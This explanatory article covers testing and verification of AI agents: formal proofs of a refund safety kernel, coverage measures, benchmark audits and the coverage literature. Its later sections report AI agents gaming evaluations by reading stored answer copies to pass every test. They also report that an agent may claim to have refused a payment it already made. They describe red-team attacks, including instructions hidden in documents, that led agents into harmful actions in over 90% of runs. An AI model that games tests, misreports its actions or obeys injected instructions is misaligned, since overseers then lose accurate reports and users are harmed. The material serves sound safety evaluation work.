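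AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, justified the service by saying that an agent that errs in 0.1% of steps has only a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake (the correct figure is about 37%). ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* also quotes him as saying that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". That claim is too strong, because a language model can misread the company's documents before any logic applies. According to UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents*, Shawn Bice, an AWS vice-president, claimed only that the service can check every combination of actions within a specified model.

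### What the Unfireable Safety Kernel proved

People mean many different things by "formally verified", as Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, for example, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) prove that parts of their safety kernel are fail-closed, first for a model and then for a piece of the Rust code that customers run.

They used Z3 to prove this theorem about the model:

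∀σ: gate_ok(σ) ∧ fail_closed_config(σ) ⇒ allow(σ) ∧ ¬transport_error(σ)

Here σ is any state of the system. If the gate lets an action through while the system is set to fail closed, then the kernel answered "allow" and no communication error occurred. A statement of the form "if A, then B" is trivially true when A can never happen or B can never be false. Dobrin and Chmiel therefore also checked that the model can reach the opposite setting, in which the gate fails open.

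The proof about real code concerns a circuit breaker, a component that stops sending requests to the kernel after repeated failures, waits for a cooldown period and then sends a single trial request. One short function decides whether a request may proceed, based on the breaker's state (closed, open or half-open), whether the cooldown is over and whether a trial is already under way. Kani verified four properties of this function, including that an open breaker refuses every request until the cooldown ends. The running program calls the same function, so there is no separate model that could come to differ from the code.

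The function takes one of three states and two yes-or-no facts, so it has only twelve possible inputs. Dobrin and Chmiel also wrote an ordinary test that tries all twelve, which for code this small gives the same assurance as Kani's proof.

The function decides whether to contact the kernel, not whether the agent may carry out the action. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that they tested but did not prove correct the code that applies the policy and the code that signs approvals, so the part of their system that corresponds to `decide` has no proof. They propose extending the method to that part by moving each decision into a small function without side effects, which the refund kernel already is.

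### The falling cost of proofs

The main argument against proving software correct used to be the work it took. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for the C compiler CompCert are eight times the length of the compiler.

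Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected language models to change this because writing proofs suits them unusually well. If a model invents nonsense, it does no harm, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The largest demonstration so far came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned each of the libraries' existing fuzz tests into a theorem about all inputs up to a set size, then wrote the proof. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and a typical one has 600,000, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them.

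Trying to prove these theorems also uncovered bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude fixed bugs that it found and proved the corrected versions.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) specifies that the guarantee covers 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a simulated computer. Within those limits, the program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, but it can still have other bugs. This guarantee is modest for a safety kernel. The refund kernel would satisfy it even though it returns "allow" on a NaN score, because returning "allow" is not a crash.

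Other projects have proved more demanding properties. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a proof that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches its specification. In a separate project on Signal's protocol, an AI tool took half a day and less than $500 to do work that had taken three specialists five months, according to Inc. Russia.

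Proving a five-line kernel correct was never the hard part, so easier proofs matter more for the code around it, such as the parser that turns the model's tool call into an amount and a recipient.

### When the proof is valid and the kernel is still wrong

The theorem about refunds over 500 doesn't cover an amount of NaN. In that case `amount > 500` is false, so the kernel can return "allow" and the shop can approve a refund of an undefined amount, even though the theorem is true and its proof is valid. An engineer who had instead written the rule as "if the kernel allows a refund, its amount is at most 500" would have found this fault. The two versions are equivalent for ordinary numbers, and neither would catch a refund of −40.

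Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work moves to writing the specification and choosing the right model. An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much the specification matters. Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs, each a violation of a rule the software should obey. The model found eight by attempting informal proofs when it had to work out the rules itself, and all 21 when the researchers supplied them (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026). It may have remembered some of the older bugs from training, but that would have helped in both conditions.

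If a language model also drafts the specification, the same misreading of the policy can end up in both the code and the theorem. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that automating specifications can create a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports.

The formal model can also differ from the program that runs. Anthropic's FlashProve, a system for proving which language model produced a reply, consists of a paper, Lean definitions and working code. Its developers do not promise that the three agree, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Proving the compiled program directly, as in the Signal and 123-library projects, removes much of this gap. In 2024, the Cedar team decided against proving its Rust code correct because the tools could not yet handle it,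 but said this might change.

Even then, the proof assumes that everything underneath the program works. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the software that Lean programs run on. Attackers can often exploit this kind of memory error.

### Why provers still run tests

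Tests run the real program on a real computer, so they can expose a false assumption in the proof. Inc. Russia quotes Will Wilson, chief executive of the testing company Antithesis, as saying that the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found more faults in the code.

Comparing two versions of a program is especially useful, but the choice of inputs affects which differences it finds. Dobrin and Chmiel wrote their kernel in Python, then translated it into Rust. On 1,000 generated requests, the two versions gave identical output apart from fields such as timestamps. Later, a daily comparison using the live Rust kernel found nine differences on its first run, including differences in decisions and in the order of checks. A quicker comparison that tried only a sample of the requests had missed all nine.

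Random inputs can be badly distributed even when every value is possible. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator that returns 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, 2 an eighth, and so on. It returns a number above 30 about once in two billion tries. If the shop generated refund amounts this way, its tests would almost certainly never include one over 500. Ng and colleagues built a tool for proving how often a generator produces the cases that matter, and used it on Cedar's test generators.

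Testing a property first can also save the effort of trying to prove a false one. Cedar's tests found three bugs in the rule about type errors, all before the team had finished the proof.

The shop can do the same with Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing. A tester writes the property "if the kernel allows a refund, its score is below 0.8", and Hypothesis generates scores to test it. By default, the floating-point values it tries include NaN, so it is likely to find the fault within seconds. A differential test could easily miss the fault, because a colleague writing a second kernel from the same policy might also type `score >= 0.8`. Both kernels would then allow the refund, and the test would report no disagreement.

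## The case for measuring the behaviour of the whole agent

Tests and proofs of the kernel check what `decide` returns for a single proposal. Some engineers think this is too narrow, because an agent can do harm through a series of actions that the rules allow individually.

Suppose two customers are both called Ana Silva, and one asks for a refund of 40. The agent searches for the name, finds two matches, picks the wrong one without asking and proposes the refund. Refunds are on the permitted list, the score is low, the amount is small and the recipient is known, so the kernel returns "allow". That is correct under the policy, so no test of the kernel would fail.

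In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mistake by an agent that handles email. The agent had to reply to an invoice using the payment link from the same email. It replied in the right conversation but took the link from a different message, which was forwarded and possibly malicious. They point out that an agent can go wrong when it looks something up, acts on outdated information, or doesn't check that an action worked.

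On this view, testers should cover the agent's behaviour, meaning the sequences of tool calls it makes and the situations in which it makes them. It is hard to say how much of that behaviour a set of tests has reached.

### One input runs the whole network

Measuring branch coverage of the model itself does not help. Each neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights fixed during training, adds up the results and passes on a number. The code for this is a set of loops that run in much the same way for every input. The model executes nearly the same instructions for a question about a lost parcel as for an attempt to steal money, and only the numbers differ. The aerospace engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer conclude in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give a network 100% structural coverage.

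### Neuron coverage

Researchers tried to fix this by counting neurons instead of branches. In 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. Ma and colleagues then divided each neuron's range of outputs during training into many sections and counted how many the tests reached. Others adapted MC/DC to check whether a change in one neuron could by itself change the sign of a neuron in the next layer.

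The early evidence was that coverage rose when researchers added adversarial images (images altered to fool the network), but this also made the test set larger. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) showed that adding ordinary images can raise coverage just as much. In an image-recognition network, 5,000 ordinary images covered 58.5% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

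The researchers then compared test sets of equal size, using nine combinations of network and data from image recognition, driving and speech. In general, sets with higher neuron coverage did not contain noticeably more inputs that the network got wrong. Surprise coverage, which measures how far the network's internal activity on a test input differs from its activity on the training data, did better. One version of it tracked errors at least moderately well in more than half of the nine combinations, but its results were unstable and it had settings that were hard to choose.

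### What aviation regulators ask for instead

Aviation authorities had to find another kind of evidence for learned components, since their rules for ordinary software depend on structural coverage. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published guidance in March 2024 that asks developers for several things:

- Tests for every requirement, with an analysis confirming that none lacks a test.
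- Evidence that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't upset the model anywhere in its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it is meant to work in.
- Tests in adverse conditions such as fog, with inputs from outside the domain and with inputs designed to mislead the model.
- A generalisation bound, which limits how much worse the model may perform in service than it did in development.

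The bound takes the form

P(*G* < ε) > 1 − δ

where *G* is the gap between the error rate in development and the error rate in service, ε is the largest gap the developer will tolerate, and δ is the accepted chance that the statement is wrong. One classical result, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

*G* < √((*d* · ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *d* measures how flexible the type of model is. With *d* = 1,000, *N* = 100,000 and δ = 5%, the formula allows a gap of up to 23 percentage points. Reducing that to one point would take about 124 million examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks, and suggests developers could instead calculate a bound from a large separate test set.

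The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts more weight on evidence about the finished model than on how developers trained it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it wants to know the model's expected error, how confident the developer can be in its output, how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs. The FAA has agreed on evidence of this kind for a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. The software is at level D, where failures have only minor effects, and the pilot makes the decision.

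Neither approach yet covers the most critical software. SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only up to level C. It leaves out levels A and B, the two levels at which DO-178C requires branch coverage. EASA's objectives have no approved method for meeting them, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidance yet specifies which tools or methods to use.

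This approach would also be hard to apply to the shop's agent. An altitude recommender has a limited set of inputs, and its developer can write down the valid range of each, whereas a customer can send the agent any text. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed large language models among the emerging technologies it planned to discuss.

### Five measures of what an agent did

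Coverage measures for agents can avoid the inside of the network altogether and count what the agent does. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines five:

| Measure | What it counts | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Share of the available tools that the agent used in at least one test | 3 of 10 tools gives 30% |
| Decision paths | Distinct sequences of actions and tools, divided by an estimate of how many exist | Look up the order, pay the refund, reply |
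| States | Distinct situations the agent reached, after the tester groups similar ones together | Waiting for approval with one refund already paid |
| Boundaries | Share of the extreme values of tool arguments that tests came close to | The smallest and largest refund the payment tool accepts |
| Models | Share of the supported language models that the tests used | 1 of 4 models gives 25% |

Bhardwaj combines the five measures with a geometric mean, which multiplies their values and takes the fifth root. If four measures are at 100% and the fifth is at 25%, the overall figure is 76%, compared with an ordinary average of 85%. If any measure is zero, the overall figure is zero.

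Some of these figures are easy to act on. If no test has ever used one of an agent's tools, a team can find that gap in recordings of past runs without paying for new ones. But the measures are coarse. A decision path records which tools the agent used and in what order, but not the arguments, so refunds of 40 and 6,000 follow the same path, as do refunds to the right Ana and the wrong one. Boundary coverage includes arguments, but only at the extremes of what each tool accepts. The limit of 500 is set in the kernel rather than the tool, so a test with a refund of exactly 500 would not count.

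Bhardwaj also adapts mutation testing, which suffers less from this problem because it measures whether the tests detect a change. The mutants are altered agents, for example with an instruction missing from the prompt, a tool removed or an older model in place of the current one. Even an unchanged agent varies from run to run, so a mutant counts as killed only if the results change by more than chance would explain.

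### Estimating the paths nobody has seen

Nobody knows how many decision paths an agent could take, so AgentAssay borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of them. Let *d* now be the number of distinct paths in the test runs, *f*₁ the number that appeared exactly once and *f*₂ the number that appeared exactly twice. The estimated total is

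*d* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Suppose the shop's test runs produced 40 distinct paths, of which 20 appeared once and 5 appeared twice. The estimated total is 40 + 400/10 = 80 paths, so by this estimate the tests have covered 50% of them. Seeing many paths only once suggests that many more have not turned up yet, whereas few would probably be left to find if most had appeared several times.

The formula comes from comparing the chances of seeing a path zero, one or two times. If a path appears λ times on average over the whole set of runs, and its count follows the Poisson distribution (the usual one for rare events), those chances are e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. Adding each of them up over all paths gives the expected values of *f*₀, *f*₁ and *f*₂, the numbers of paths seen zero, one and two times. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the expected *f*₁ is at most twice the expected *f*₀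 times the expected *f*₂. The expected number of unseen paths is therefore at least *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), with *f*₁ and *f*₂ replaced by their expected values.

The two sides are equal only if every path is equally likely. Real agents have a few common paths and many rare ones, so 80 is better read as a low estimate of the total, and 50% as a high estimate of coverage.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that they all come from the same mix of requests, handled by the same agent. These assumptions fail if a tester writes 200 deliberately varied cases or if the model changes halfway through. Even when they hold, the estimate applies only to the mix of requests in the tests, so it does not cover an attacker who writes unusual messages.

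Small changes in the data can change the result a lot. If the next run produces a path that no earlier run took, *d* rises to 41 and *f*₁ to 21. The estimated total becomes 85, and coverage falls to 48%. If the next run instead repeats one of the paths seen once, coverage rises to 57% although the tests have found nothing new. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the measure can fall temporarily. If the developer has laid out the agent's possible steps in a diagram, listing every path up to a chosen length is a more robust alternative.

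### What a benchmark leaves out

An agent can also pass a published safety benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that many teams share. The SafeAudit method from Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper estimates how much unsafe behaviour such a benchmark misses. It works in five steps:

1. A language model studies the agent's tools, lists sequences of calls that a real user might set off, and works out how each could end badly.
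2. The model turns each of these patterns into concrete test cases with different users and different ways of delegating. One user may be in a hurry, for example, and another may have told the agent not to ask for confirmation.
3. For each case in the existing benchmark, a model writes a short rule saying what the agent must or must not do, specific enough to prevent the unsafe behaviour in that case. An algorithm picks a small set of rules that together deal with the benchmark's cases, and a person removes duplicates.
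4. The researchers run the new cases and add the rules to the agent's prompt one at a time. After each addition they rerun the cases that are still unsafe, and drop any that have become safe.
5. Cases that are still unsafe with every rule in place count as uncovered. Their share of all the new cases is the uncovered rate.

For the shop, a benchmark case about a refund to a stranger might produce the rule "You must not pay a recipient who is not on file". That rule would not exclude the case of the two Anas, so the case would count as uncovered.

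Chen and colleagues audited three benchmarks (Agent-SafetyBench, AgentHarm and ToolSafety) in four environments each, such as email, finance and travel, with 500 new cases per environment. They summarise the result as more than 20% uncovered on average, but the rate ranged from 5.6% to 78% and was below 20% in 17 of the 36 combinations of environment and model.

The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, small models from 2024. Newer models did better in a follow-up on five environments from Agent-SafetyBench. GPT-5 left between 6.6% and 13.4% uncovered, Claude 4.5 Haiku between 10.8% and 26.8%, and Qwen3-32B between 27.8% and 46.4%. Even GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the headline figure is weak evidence about the agents companies are deploying today.

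The figure also doesn't measure the probability of harm in ordinary use, because the model that writes the cases is searching for unsafe behaviour. A case can remain unsafe because the benchmark has no relevant rule or because the agent failed to apply one. The second reason probably explains much of the difference between models, and Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its skill at applying the rules to new situations. They suggest trying the same rules in an external checker instead of the prompt. A checker that enforced a rule about recipients on file would be a safety kernel.

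The new cases are useful whatever the percentage means. In most environments, more than half of the unsafe cases found showed a pattern that the benchmark did not contain. A team can turn each of them into a permanent test.

### Checking what changed

*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes VERA, a testing system that starts with the dangers instead of an existing benchmark. A language model read about 800 research papers and sorted what it found into 124 risks, 77 methods of attack and 30 environments. A test case combines one of each, such as leaking data (the risk) through instructions hidden in a document (the attack) on a code-sharing site (the environment).

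There are 286,440 such combinations. The system sampled ten environments for each pair of risk and attack method, then threw out combinations that made no sense or repeated others. That left 39,078 candidate goals, from which it built 1,600 working cases. All eight broad groups of risk appear in all ten broad groups of environment. Coverage is much thinner at the finer level, where the 1,600 cases can cover at most 17% of the 9,548 pairs of risk and attack method, because each case contains only one pair.

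VERA's main strength is how it decides whether harm occurred. Each case runs in a sealed copy of the agent's working environment, with real email, payment and code-hosting software but no real customers. When the run ends, a short program first checks the final state of the environment, for instance whether money has left an account. If the goal can't be checked that way, the program checks the record of tool calls. It uses the agent's reply only when the words themselves are the harm, as when the agent reveals a password.

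Feng and colleagues chose this order because an agent may say it refused a payment it has already made, or agree to a payment that then fails. A tool call is better evidence than a reply, but it shows only that the agent attempted the action.

A second agent plays the attacker, sending up to ten messages per case and changing its approach after each response. Across four widely used agents (OpenClaw, Hermes, Codex and Claude Code), it brought about the harm in 90.6% of runs when it controlled only the user's messages, and in 93.9% when it could also alter what the tools returned. These rates show that agents with safety training can still be led, one plausible step at a time, into actions that cause real damage. They don't show how often ordinary customers would encounter such harm, because the attacker was persistent and was trying to cause it.

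### Who decides what counts as everything

Advocates of kernel testing object that these percentages have no fixed denominator. Two testers using the same coverage tool will agree that the refund kernel has eight branch outcomes, but for a whole agent, somebody has to decide which behaviours to count.

AgentAssay's state coverage score depends partly on the tester's choices. The score is 1 − e^(−*s*/λ), where *s* is the number of distinct states the tests reached and λ here is the number the tester expects an agent of this kind to have. If the tests reach 100 states, a tester who expects 50 reports 86% coverage and one who expects 200 reports 39%. The tester also decides which situations count as the same state, which can change *s*.

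VERA measures coverage against a list of risks drawn from the research literature. A new risk enters the list only if at least five papers or attack scenarios support it, so a danger that researchers have not yet noticed cannot show up as a gap in coverage. SafeAudit avoids a fixed list, but its result depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. In the email environment from Agent-SafetyBench, the uncovered rate was 56.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% with GPT-5.

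Branch coverage has a milder form of the same weakness, since deleting the check for a missing score can raise the kernel's coverage. A team can still learn something from an arbitrary denominator if it keeps the denominator fixed, because a drop in tool coverage between versions of the agent then means that the tests no longer exercise something they used to. But a team can't reasonably treat a threshold such as "90% state coverage" as equivalent to 90% branch coverage.

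### When another model marks the answers

The other objection is that the test oracle is less reliable for the whole agent than for the kernel. The kernel's right answer is one word that follows from the policy. A whole conversation is harder to judge, so researchers often have a language model do it, and that model makes mistakes.

SafeAudit's main judge is a small model that its makers trained for the task, with an accuracy of 91.5%. The method is unusually sensitive to the judge's errors, because a case leaves the pool the first time the judge calls it safe. If the judge missed 8.5% of unsafe runs, independently each time, a case that was unsafe in every run would have a 41% chance of staying in the pool for ten rounds. The real loss is probably smaller, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar runs. False alarms wrongly keep safe cases in the pool, which raises the uncovered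 rate. Chen and colleagues repeated four of their tests with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The uncovered rate fell from 56.4% to 45.8% for email and rose from 37.8% to 43.6% for banking. SafeAudit still found more uncovered cases than the simpler comparison method, so the ranking of methods is more reliable than the percentages.

Judges do worse when somebody uses their scores to improve a system automatically. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on months of doing this, mostly for contract review. In one prototype, a model rated the quality of code from 1 to 5, and a second model kept rewriting the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to human experts' ratings. One rewrite replaced all the criteria with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without ratings, so the surrounding program filled in a 3 for everything. Because a constant 3 was slightly closer to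 the experts' average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty instructions.

In another case, agents passed 100% of their tests by reading stored copies of the answers, though their true success rate was 68%. Wahi's test sets were small, with between 9 and 100 cases, and all the models came from one family, so the report can't show how common such failures are. But several of the failures had nothing to do with the judge's intelligence. The program that filled in the 3s was ordinary code, and it made the same kind of mistake as the release gate that counted unfinished checks as passes.

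Wahi recommends treating the judge's verdict as advice. Fixed checks in code determine the final result, and a model's approval can never override a failed check. He also includes test cases that no agent could pass honestly, so a perfect score reveals cheating.

VERA follows the first part of this advice, but its checks still depend on a language model, which writes each checking program. The program gives the same verdict every time, even if the model misunderstood what would count as harm. If the attacking agent reports that it failed, the system records the run as safe without running the check. This prevents false alarms, but it would miss any harm that the attacking agent did not detect.

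The shop can often do better, because it sets up its own test cases. A tester who creates two customers called Ana Silva knows which of them is owed 40. After the run, a few lines of ordinary code can read the payment records and check that this Ana received 40 and the other received nothing. A person or a model would still be needed only to judge questions such as whether the agent's reply misled her.

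## Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Supporters and critics of full branch coverage disagree partly about whether tests with higher coverage detect more faults, which researchers can measure. They usually collect many sets of tests for one program, measure each set's coverage, count the faults it detects, and calculate the correlation between the two. Results range from almost no correlation to a very strong one, largely because researchers chose their tests and faults differently.

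### 31,000 test suites for five programs

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) studied five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. The developers had written 628 to 7,947 tests for each program. The researchers drew 31,000 random suites from these tests, in batches of 1,000 suites of the same size (3 tests, 10, 30 and so on). They measured each suite's coverage and how many mutants (small artificial faults) it detected.

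They compared the two figures using Kendall's τ. This is the share of suite pairs in which the suite with higher coverage also detects more mutants, minus the share in which it detects fewer. A τ of 1 means that the suite with higher coverage always detects more mutants, and 0 means that coverage doesn't predict which suite detects more.

When the researchers ignored suite size, τ for branch coverage was between 0.80 and 0.95 in all five programs. A τ of 0.95 means that the suite with higher coverage detects more mutants in about 39 out of 40 pairs. When they compared only suites of the same size, τ fell, typically to a low or moderate level (below 0.7). For Joda Time, a date library, it dropped from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which reads Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

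Coverage predicted how many faults a test suite reached better than it predicted how well the suite checked the code it ran. With suite size held constant, coverage had a moderate correlation with the share of all mutants detected, but only a low correlation with the share detected among mutants in code the suite ran.

Stricter kinds of coverage were no better at predicting how well tests find faults. Statement coverage, branch coverage and a measure similar to MC/DC that requires every combination of conditions rose and fell almost together. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that aviation's MC/DC requirement may add cost without improving quality.

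Their method left out the faults that are hardest to detect, because they assumed that any mutant the developers' full set of tests missed was equivalent to the original program, and dropped it. In Apache POI, this removed 35% of the mutants. A fault like the refund kernel's mishandling of NaN, which all eight tests miss, would not have been counted.

### Why the number of tests matters

The refund kernel shows how suite size can create a correlation between coverage and fault detection. Two tests drawn at random from the kernel's eight tests cover, on average, 4.6 of the eight branch outcomes and kill 1.7 of the five mutants described earlier. Six random tests cover 7.4 outcomes and kill 4.2 mutants on average. Larger suites do better on both measures, so the two would rise together even if coverage were useless for choosing tests.

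When two test sets are the same size, the one with lower coverage can find more faults. The original five tests have 100% branch coverage and kill three of the five mutants. A different five (missing score, large refund, unknown recipient, exactly 500 and exactly 0.8) have 87.5% coverage, because none of them includes a forbidden action, but they kill all five mutants. They would still not detect the removal of the permitted-list check, which was not one of the mutants.

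Holding test suite size constant can also mislead, according to Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. They point out that developers add a test because it does something new, rather than picking 30 at random, so the size of the suite is a by-product.

They also found a statistical problem in studies that ask whether a suite detects one particular fault. In one example, 23 of 6,068 tests detect a fault in the Closure compiler, so a random tenth of the tests includes at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. Because almost every suite succeeds, the results vary little and the highest possible correlation is about 0.56, so a researcher could mistake a perfect relationship for a mediocre one. This problem matters less for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted thousands of mutants at once, but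 they did pick their tests at random.

Chen and colleagues tried a more realistic method on 231 real faults in Java projects. For each fault, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it added coverage. At every step they compared the tests kept so far with a random set of the same size. The sets chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault.

Coverage stopped helping once the tests had reached everything they could. The most effective strategy was to choose tests by coverage until that point, then choose tests that killed more mutants. The researchers also found that cutting a suite down to just enough tests to keep its coverage often discarded the tests that detected the fault. In the refund kernel, this would mean going back from eight tests to five and losing both tests of the exact limits.

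### Studies of real bugs

Kochhar, Thung and Lo (2015), in *Code Coverage and Test Suite Effectiveness*, found evidence in favour of coverage. They used 67 past bugs from HTTPClient, a networking library, and 92 from Rhino, which runs JavaScript. For each bug, a tool generated random tests from the corrected program. A suite detected the bug if it passed on the corrected version and failed on the earlier one. The correlation between branch coverage and detection was 0.60 for HTTPClient and 0.74 for Rhino. (These and the remaining correlations in this section also run from −1 to 1, but most of them measure how closely the data follow a straight line.)

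However, the suites ranged from about 7 tests to about 4,000, and the researchers did not hold size constant. Size alone correlated with detection at 0.70 in HTTPClient and 0.37 in Rhino. Even the largest suites covered only 22.5% of HTTPClient's branches and 16.5% of Rhino's on average, so the study provides little evidence about a kernel with nearly 100% coverage.

Gren and Antinyan (2019), in *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality*, asked whether fully covered code has fewer remaining bugs. At a large telecommunications company, they found 680 files whose coverage had stayed at either 0% or 100% for a year, and counted the bugs that later tests and customers found in each file. The correlation with branch coverage was −0.19, so covered files had slightly fewer bugs, but coverage accounted for only 3.6% of the variation. Several fully covered files had more than one bug.

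The company's developers chose which files to test. If they had concentrated on the riskiest ones, some of the benefit would have been hidden. Gren and Antinyan asked groups of developers how they chose and found no such pattern, but did not adjust for the size or complexity of the files.

All of these programs are far larger than a safety kernel. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that their suites rarely reached very high coverage, and that some earlier researchers had found a benefit only at those levels. They consider such a benefit irrelevant to most developers, who they say will never reach 90%. It matters a great deal to a kernel team, which can reach 100% in an afternoon.

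The few experiments on tiny programs are not encouraging, though. Inozemtseva and Holmes summarise one in which the largest program had 78 lines. Once the number of tests was taken into account, branch coverage had no relationship with fault detection, but a stricter measure did. That measure follows each value from where the program sets it to every place the program uses it. Another experiment on programs of that size found that stricter coverage helped only above 80%, and then only slightly.

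### When language models write the tests

In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents wrote 16.4% of the code changes that added tests in ten open-source projects. In the three projects where the researchers could measure coverage, the agents' tests raised it about as much as people's tests did. The researchers left the question of whether these tests detect faults to future work.

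Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, examined that question with 11 models, some of which they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for 13 versions in all. Each version wrote tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug. The models produced 101,123 tests. The researchers repeatedly drew 100 methods with their tests, and compared the average coverage with the share of bugs detected. When the models had seen the corrected code, the results for branch coverage were:

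| What the researchers compared | Correlation with bugs detected |
|---|---|
| Tests from all models mixed together | 0.39 |
| Tests from a single model | mostly below 0.2 |
| The average results of the 13 versions | 0.86 |

Other ways of measuring coverage gave between 0.19 and 0.48 for the mixed tests. The high figure between models comes from only 13 data points, but it barely changed when the researchers limited every suite to five or ten tests. It is probably high because better models write tests that reach more code and check it more carefully. If so, coverage could help a team choose a model, but it would be little help in choosing between two suites from the same model, which is closer to the decision a team faces when it tests one kernel.

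Suite size mattered much less here than in the 2014 study. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a model writes roughly as many tests as a method needs, whereas when tests are drawn at random from a large program's suite, drawing more of them raises coverage.

The correlations were weak in all three comparisons when the models saw the buggy code instead. For example, one method was supposed to report that two pieces of text were equal even if Java stored them in different formats, but the buggy version reported that they were different. A model that read the buggy version wrote a test requiring that wrong answer, but it wrote the right test when it read the corrected version. The wrong test adds as much coverage as the right one, and the same is true when a developer copies the kernel's wrong output into a test. The models in the experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder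 to mislead.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) scores how much of the written task description a set of tests addresses, without looking at the code. A higher score was associated with more detected faults, even after controlling for the number of tests. In one comparison using sets of three tests, going from no prompt coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detecting a fault by 7 to 9 percentage points. The effect disappeared for larger sets, which already detected most faults. The equivalent for a safety kernel is to check that every rule in the policy has a test.

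### Ten agents

Xiong and colleagues studied code much closer to a safety kernel. Their name for the code that depends on the model's output is LLM-dependent harness code. For an agent *A*, they define it as

LDH(*A*) = {*h* ∈ *H*(*A*) | ∃*s* ∈ *S* : *s* → *h*}

Here *H*(*A*) is the set of all statements in the harness, and *S* is the set of statements that call the model. The arrow means that *h* depends on *s*, either directly or through other statements. In the shop's agent, the line that reads the amount from a tool call is LLM-dependent. `decide` is also LLM-dependent because it receives that amount, as is the code that pays the refund if `decide` returns "allow". The code that opens the connection to the model is not LLM-dependent.

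On average, this code made up 22% of the agents' lines but 32% of their branches, because so much of it makes decisions. The developers' own tests gave these results for it:

| Agent | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 62% | 61% |
| OpenHands | 53% | 42% |
| OpenClaw | 51% | 53% |
| Aider | 49% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | 44% | 24% |
| PR-Agent | 26% | 17% |
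| Browser Use | 25% | 25% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 7% | 4% |
| **Average** | **41%** | **34%** |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.95, partly because mutants that the tests never execute always survive. Agents with similar coverage can still differ considerably in how many mutants their tests kill. PR-Agent and Browser Use are both written in Python and have almost the same coverage, but Browser Use's tests kill about 50% more mutants.

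The researchers also separated the mutants that no test ran (about 38% of all mutants) from those that tests ran without detecting (about 26%). More coverage could help with the unexecuted mutants, but detecting the others requires better inputs or better checks.

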